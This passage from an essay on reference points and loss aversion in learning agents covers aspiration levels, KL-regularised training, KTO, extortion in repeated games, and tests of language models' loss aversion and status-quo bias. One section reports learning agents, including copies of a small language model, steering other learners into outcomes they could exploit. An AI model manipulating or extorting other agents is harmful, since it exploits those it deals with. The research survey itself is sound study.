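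Beggs also studies learners that respond more strongly to bad surprises than to good ones. In a one-step problem, if the learning rate shrinks suitably, the estimate settles at the value V for which

(average good surprise) = λ × (average bad surprise)

where both averages are taken over all outcomes and λ is the ratio of the two responses. Beggs proves that this value is unique and that the estimate reaches it from any starting point.

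In the example of the two threats, let λ be 2. Defying leaves the agent with 10 units or, with probability p, with 3. The agent's estimate of the value of defying settles at (10 − 4p)/(1 + p), which falls to 6, the value of yielding, at p = 0.40. This threshold is the same for both threats because the agent is learning about final holdings. Unequal learning makes the agent more cautious, but its choice still doesn't depend on what it held at the start. If it instead responds twice as strongly to good surprises as to bad ones, both thresholds are 0.73.

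### Aspiration levels

Some learning rules compare each payoff with an aspiration level, the payoff the learner regards as satisfactory. Tilman Börgers and Rajiv Sarin studied such a rule in *Naive Reinforcement Learning with Endogenous Aspirations* (2000). The learner becomes more likely to repeat an action if its payoff is above the aspiration level and less likely if it is below. The aspiration level also moves toward the payoffs the learner receives.

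Suppose a learner chooses between payoffs of 10 and 6, with equal probability at first. Each unit of payoff above the aspiration level closes 5 percent of the gap between the chosen action's probability and 1, and each unit below it cuts that probability by 5 percent. With a fixed aspiration level of 0, either payoff makes the learner more likely to repeat its choice. If it chooses the 6 first, its chance of choosing the 6 again rises to 65 percent. The chance that it chooses the 6 every time, starting with the first choice, is about 13 percent. With an aspiration level of 8, getting the 10 makes the learner more likely to repeat its choice and getting the 6 makes it less likely, so it is certain to settle on the 10.

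Subtracting 8 from both payoffs would have the same effect as raising the aspiration level from 0 to 8. Adding a constant to every payoff can therefore change which action the agent learns, even though it doesn't change which action is best. *The Effect of Adding a Constant to All Payoffs* (1999), by Ido Erev, Yoella Bereby-Meyer and Alvin Roth, reports experiments with people on this kind of change and discusses the implications for models of reinforcement learning.

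An aspiration level is a reference point. Suppose two learners, one with an aspiration level of 10 and the other with 6, yield to the same threat and keep 6 units. The first becomes 20 percent less likely to yield next time, and the second doesn't change. When aspirations adapt, the first learner's resistance fades as its aspiration level falls toward 6.

### Sticking with familiar options

A learner may also keep choosing a familiar option because it has stopped trying the alternatives. For example, if the probability of punishment is 0.3, defying leaves an agent with 7.9 units on average and yielding leaves it with 6. Suppose the agent doesn't know the odds, estimates each option by the average of its past results, and always picks the option with the higher estimate. If it is punished the first time it defies, its estimate for defying is 3, so it yields from then on and never learns that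 punishment is fairly rare. This happens to 30 percent of such agents after their first try, and to some others later. Jerker Denrell and James March named this the hot stove effect in 2001, after the cat that sits on a hot stove once and then avoids cold ones too. Occasional random exploration corrects the estimate, which shows that the problem is a mistaken belief and not a reference point.

Repetition can also be part of the decision rule. In *Evolving choice hysteresis in reinforcement learning*, Hoxha, Sperber and Palminteri (2024) simulated learners that chose between two options, each yielding a reward of +1 or −1 with some probability. The learners had separate learning rates for outcomes that were better and worse than expected, and a choice trace for each option that rose when they chose it and faded when they didn't. A positive weight on the trace makes a learner more likely to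 repeat its choices, whatever the results.

Each population had 1,000 learners. For 200 generations, the simulation removed the worst 5 percent and duplicated the best 5 percent after every 160 choices. In six of the seven environments with stable odds, the learners evolved to learn more from good surprises than from bad ones in all 100 repetitions. The exception was an environment where the options paid off 45 and 95 percent of the time, which made bad results rarer and more informative than good ones. When the better option changed 31 times, the learners instead evolved to learn more from bad surprises.

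A tendency to repeat choices evolved much less reliably. It appeared in every run when the odds stayed fixed for 80 choices at a time, but never in the nine environments where the options swapped odds. Hoxha and colleagues suggest that repetition helps only once the learner has found the better option. This habit favors past actions rather than a level of holdings, so a learner that has often handed over units will tend to hand them over again.

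### Staying close to an earlier policy

Developers often train a language model to earn a high reward while penalizing it for departing from a reference policy, usually the model as it was before this stage of training. The penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much the two policies' probabilities differ. The best policy under this objective, which Sakhi, Arzhantsev and colleagues (2026) give in *Off-Policy Learning to Reason Works Because It Is More Pessimistic*, is

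new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward/β)

If two actions earn the same reward, the new policy prefers one to the other exactly as much as the old one did.

Suppose the reward is the number of units an agent ends with, β is 1, and the reference policy does nothing 90 percent of the time. Doing nothing defies the compellent threat, so the trained agent mostly defies it until p reaches 0.89. Doing nothing yields to the deterrent threat, so the agent mostly yields once p reaches 0.26. If the reference policy instead defied both threats 90 percent of the time, both thresholds would be 0.89. The penalty makes the reference policy's usual action the default, and the agent's holdings matter only if the reference policy already responds to them.

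The baseline b can have a similar effect when the agent learns from an older policy's attempts, because the proof that b cancels assumes that the actions come from the policy being updated. Sakhi and colleagues study methods that train on old answers without correcting for the difference between the older policy and the current one. They note that shifting the baseline then changes which policy the agent is trained toward.

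Suppose the old policy chose equally often between two answers, one with a reward of 1 and the other with a reward of 0. In the objective that Sakhi and colleagues analyze, with β = 0.5 and a baseline of 0.5, the target policy picks the better answer 83 percent of the time. With a baseline of 0, it does so 73 percent of the time, which is closer to the old policy's 50 percent. They recommend a low baseline like this because it keeps the model from committing too strongly to a few lucky answers.

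### Kahneman-Tversky optimization

One method for training language models takes its name from prospect theory. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, propose Kahneman-Tversky optimization, which needs only a label of "desirable" or "undesirable" for each answer. For an answer y, it computes

z = log[new probability of y / old probability of y] − z₀

Training then maximizes λ_D × σ(βz) for desirable answers and λ_U × σ(−βz) for undesirable ones, where σ is an S-shaped function that levels off at 0 and 1. Training therefore makes the model more likely to give desirable answers and less likely to give undesirable ones, but it has little further effect once z is far from zero.

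The reference point is z₀, the KL divergence between the new model and the old one. It measures how much more likely the new model's own answers have become on average. The method estimates z₀ from mismatched prompts and answers. Removing z₀ lowered one model's score from 53.5 to 49.5 percent on a mathematics benchmark and from 52.6 to 49.0 on a set of reasoning tasks.

The value function represents a person judging the model's answers, and only the training procedure uses it, so this reference point is not based on what the model owns or expects to receive. The function is not loss-averse by default, since λ_D and λ_U are both 1. Even when the weights differ, each depends on the answer's label, not on whether z is a gain or a loss. A model trained this way could learn to accept or refuse losses, depending on which answers people marked as desirable.

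### Learners facing extortion

Repeated games show how learners respond to pressure without being given a reference point. In one version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. *Extortion outperforms generosity in iterated Prisoners' Dilemma* (2015) describes a class of strategies, discovered by Press and Dyson, that make cooperation the other player's best reply while keeping the extortioner's surplus at a fixed multiple of the other player's.

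Suppose the extortioner's surplus is three times the other player's, where surplus is whatever a player gets above 1. A player that always cooperates then gets about 1.91 per round and the extortioner gets 3.73, while a player that always defects gets 1. A learner that cares only about its own payoff therefore does best by always cooperating, as long as the extortioner never changes its strategy. If the learner also lost half a point for every point by which the extortioner was ahead, it would gain nothing by cooperating. People seem to resist extortion more than a payoff maximizer would. In an earlier experiment that the 2015 paper cites, they cooperated half as often with extortioners as with generous partners.

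An extortioner can also learn how to exploit a particular learner. Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues trained agents over many episodes so that the agents could account for how their partners' policies changed in response to them (*Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, 2024). These agents extorted ordinary policy-gradient learners into cooperating on unfair terms.

In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) found similar behavior with two copies of a small language model, Gemma 2 2B. One copy updated its policy after every 20-round episode and treated its opponent as a fixed part of the environment. The other updated only after every five episodes and saw a running count of past outcomes. When both copies learned the first way, they ended up defecting against each other in the Prisoner's Dilemma, for a payoff of 1 each. The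 slower learner steered the faster one into outcomes it could exploit, both in that game and in two other competitive games, Matching Pennies and Chicken.

The ordinary learners gave in because they followed their own payoffs and didn't anticipate that refusing might change the other player's behavior. *Steering control of payoff-maximizing players in adaptive learning dynamics* (2023) considers the opposite arrangement, in which a fixed player refuses to give in. The player that adapts is again the one that gives in, as the payoff-maximizing player cooperates more to avoid punishment.

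### Must a trained agent value reward?

So far, we have assumed that the trained agent values what its training rewarded. Alex Turner disputes this in *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* (2022). He argues that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, and that the resulting agent need not want reward or even represent it. REINFORCE fits this description, since reward changes the policy during training and the finished policy can run without any reward signal.

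If Turner is right, a reward without a reference point doesn't guarantee a policy without one. Suppose an agent always starts training with 10 units, can never gain more, and is rewarded for the units it has at the end. The rules "keep what you started with" and "end with as many units as possible" would earn the same reward. If the agent later starts with 6 units and can safely take 4 more, it would take them under the second rule but not the first. Training with many different starting levels would penalize the first rule, so the risk depends on how varied the training was.

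The argument is weaker for agents that predict the reward of each possible plan and pick the best one, because reward then directly affects their choices. Broad training may also produce a policy that acts like a reward maximizer in nearly every situation, whatever it represents internally. Either way, we can't tell from the reward function alone how a trained agent will respond to a threat, so we have to test the agent.

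### Tests of language models

Language models learn from human writing before anyone trains them on rewards, so they might pick up human reference points from it. *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025) proposes that models acquire biases along with language, and tests five models on decisions with and without a verbal scenario. *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs* (2025) finds less consistent results, with some models giving more weight to losses and others to gains.

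*The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (Marks and Vollberg, 2026) had nine models choose between a sure amount and a coin flip, with stakes from £0.20 to £12 and 30 simulated participants per model. Estimates of λ ranged from 0.88 to 1.59. With no curvature, these values would give deterrent thresholds between 0.60 and 0.46 in the two-threats example, compared with 0.57 for an agent that weighs gains and losses equally. When the models rated how single outcomes would feel, eight of the nine rated losses as less intense than equal gains, but their choices showed little of this asymmetry, so a model's description of its feelings is a poor guide to its loss aversion.

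*Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) found a reversed endowment effect in a small reasoning model, Qwen3-4B. When asked for buying and selling prices for the same objects, the model gave a lower average price for selling than for buying. Other reasoning models showed a similar pattern. Qwen3-4B also showed little loss aversion when offered coin flips. The paper suggests that training models to be helpful may lead them to quote fair prices instead of bargaining for themselves. If so, the prices reflect how the model was trained to treat customers more than how much it values what it owns.

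A short text can change a model's apparent loss aversion. Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, offered GPT-4o coin flips that won $6 or lost between $2 and about $10, in 100 separate sessions per condition. Its average λ was 1.09 with no added text, 1.79 after it was given the abstract of the meta-analysis by Brown and colleagues, which reports strong loss aversion in people, and 1.04 after an abstract reporting almost none. The instructions told the model to answer using only the text provided, so it may have treated imitating the people in the study as its task. But in another experiment without that instruction, both GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 also became more loss-averse after reading about loss-averse people. Whether the study had 43 participants or 10,583 made little difference.

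*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) similarly found that every model had a measurable attitude to risk by default, but that its preferences changed with how the options were presented. A single measurement of λ is therefore not enough to predict how a model will respond to a differently worded threat.

*Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) comes closest to changing only the reference point. Recent models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, estimated the probability that one of two options was better for someone in each of 32 everyday decisions. The prompt labeled one option as the status quo or filled it in as the default, and stated that the assignment was random and that switching was free. None of the formal tests confirmed an effect of the status quo label or the default. By contrast, advice from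 an informed adviser moved the estimates by more than 5 percentage points in every model.

Jhang cautions that this doesn't prove the labels have no effect. One earlier study found that models preferred change on average, while another found that they preferred the status quo. Jhang suggests that earlier prompts often mixed a label with an implied recommendation, which a model could reasonably follow without having a reference point. The new test also asked models to judge other people's decisions, so a model might still behave differently when it has something of its own to give up.

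A model that resists giving something up may be reacting to the need to act rather than to the loss. *CogBias* (2026) distinguishes status quo bias from omission bias, the tendency to judge harmful inaction less harshly than equally harmful action. A test with threats could separate the two by having the units leave the model's account automatically unless it objects. A model with omission bias would tend to let them go, while one attached to its current holdings would tend to object.
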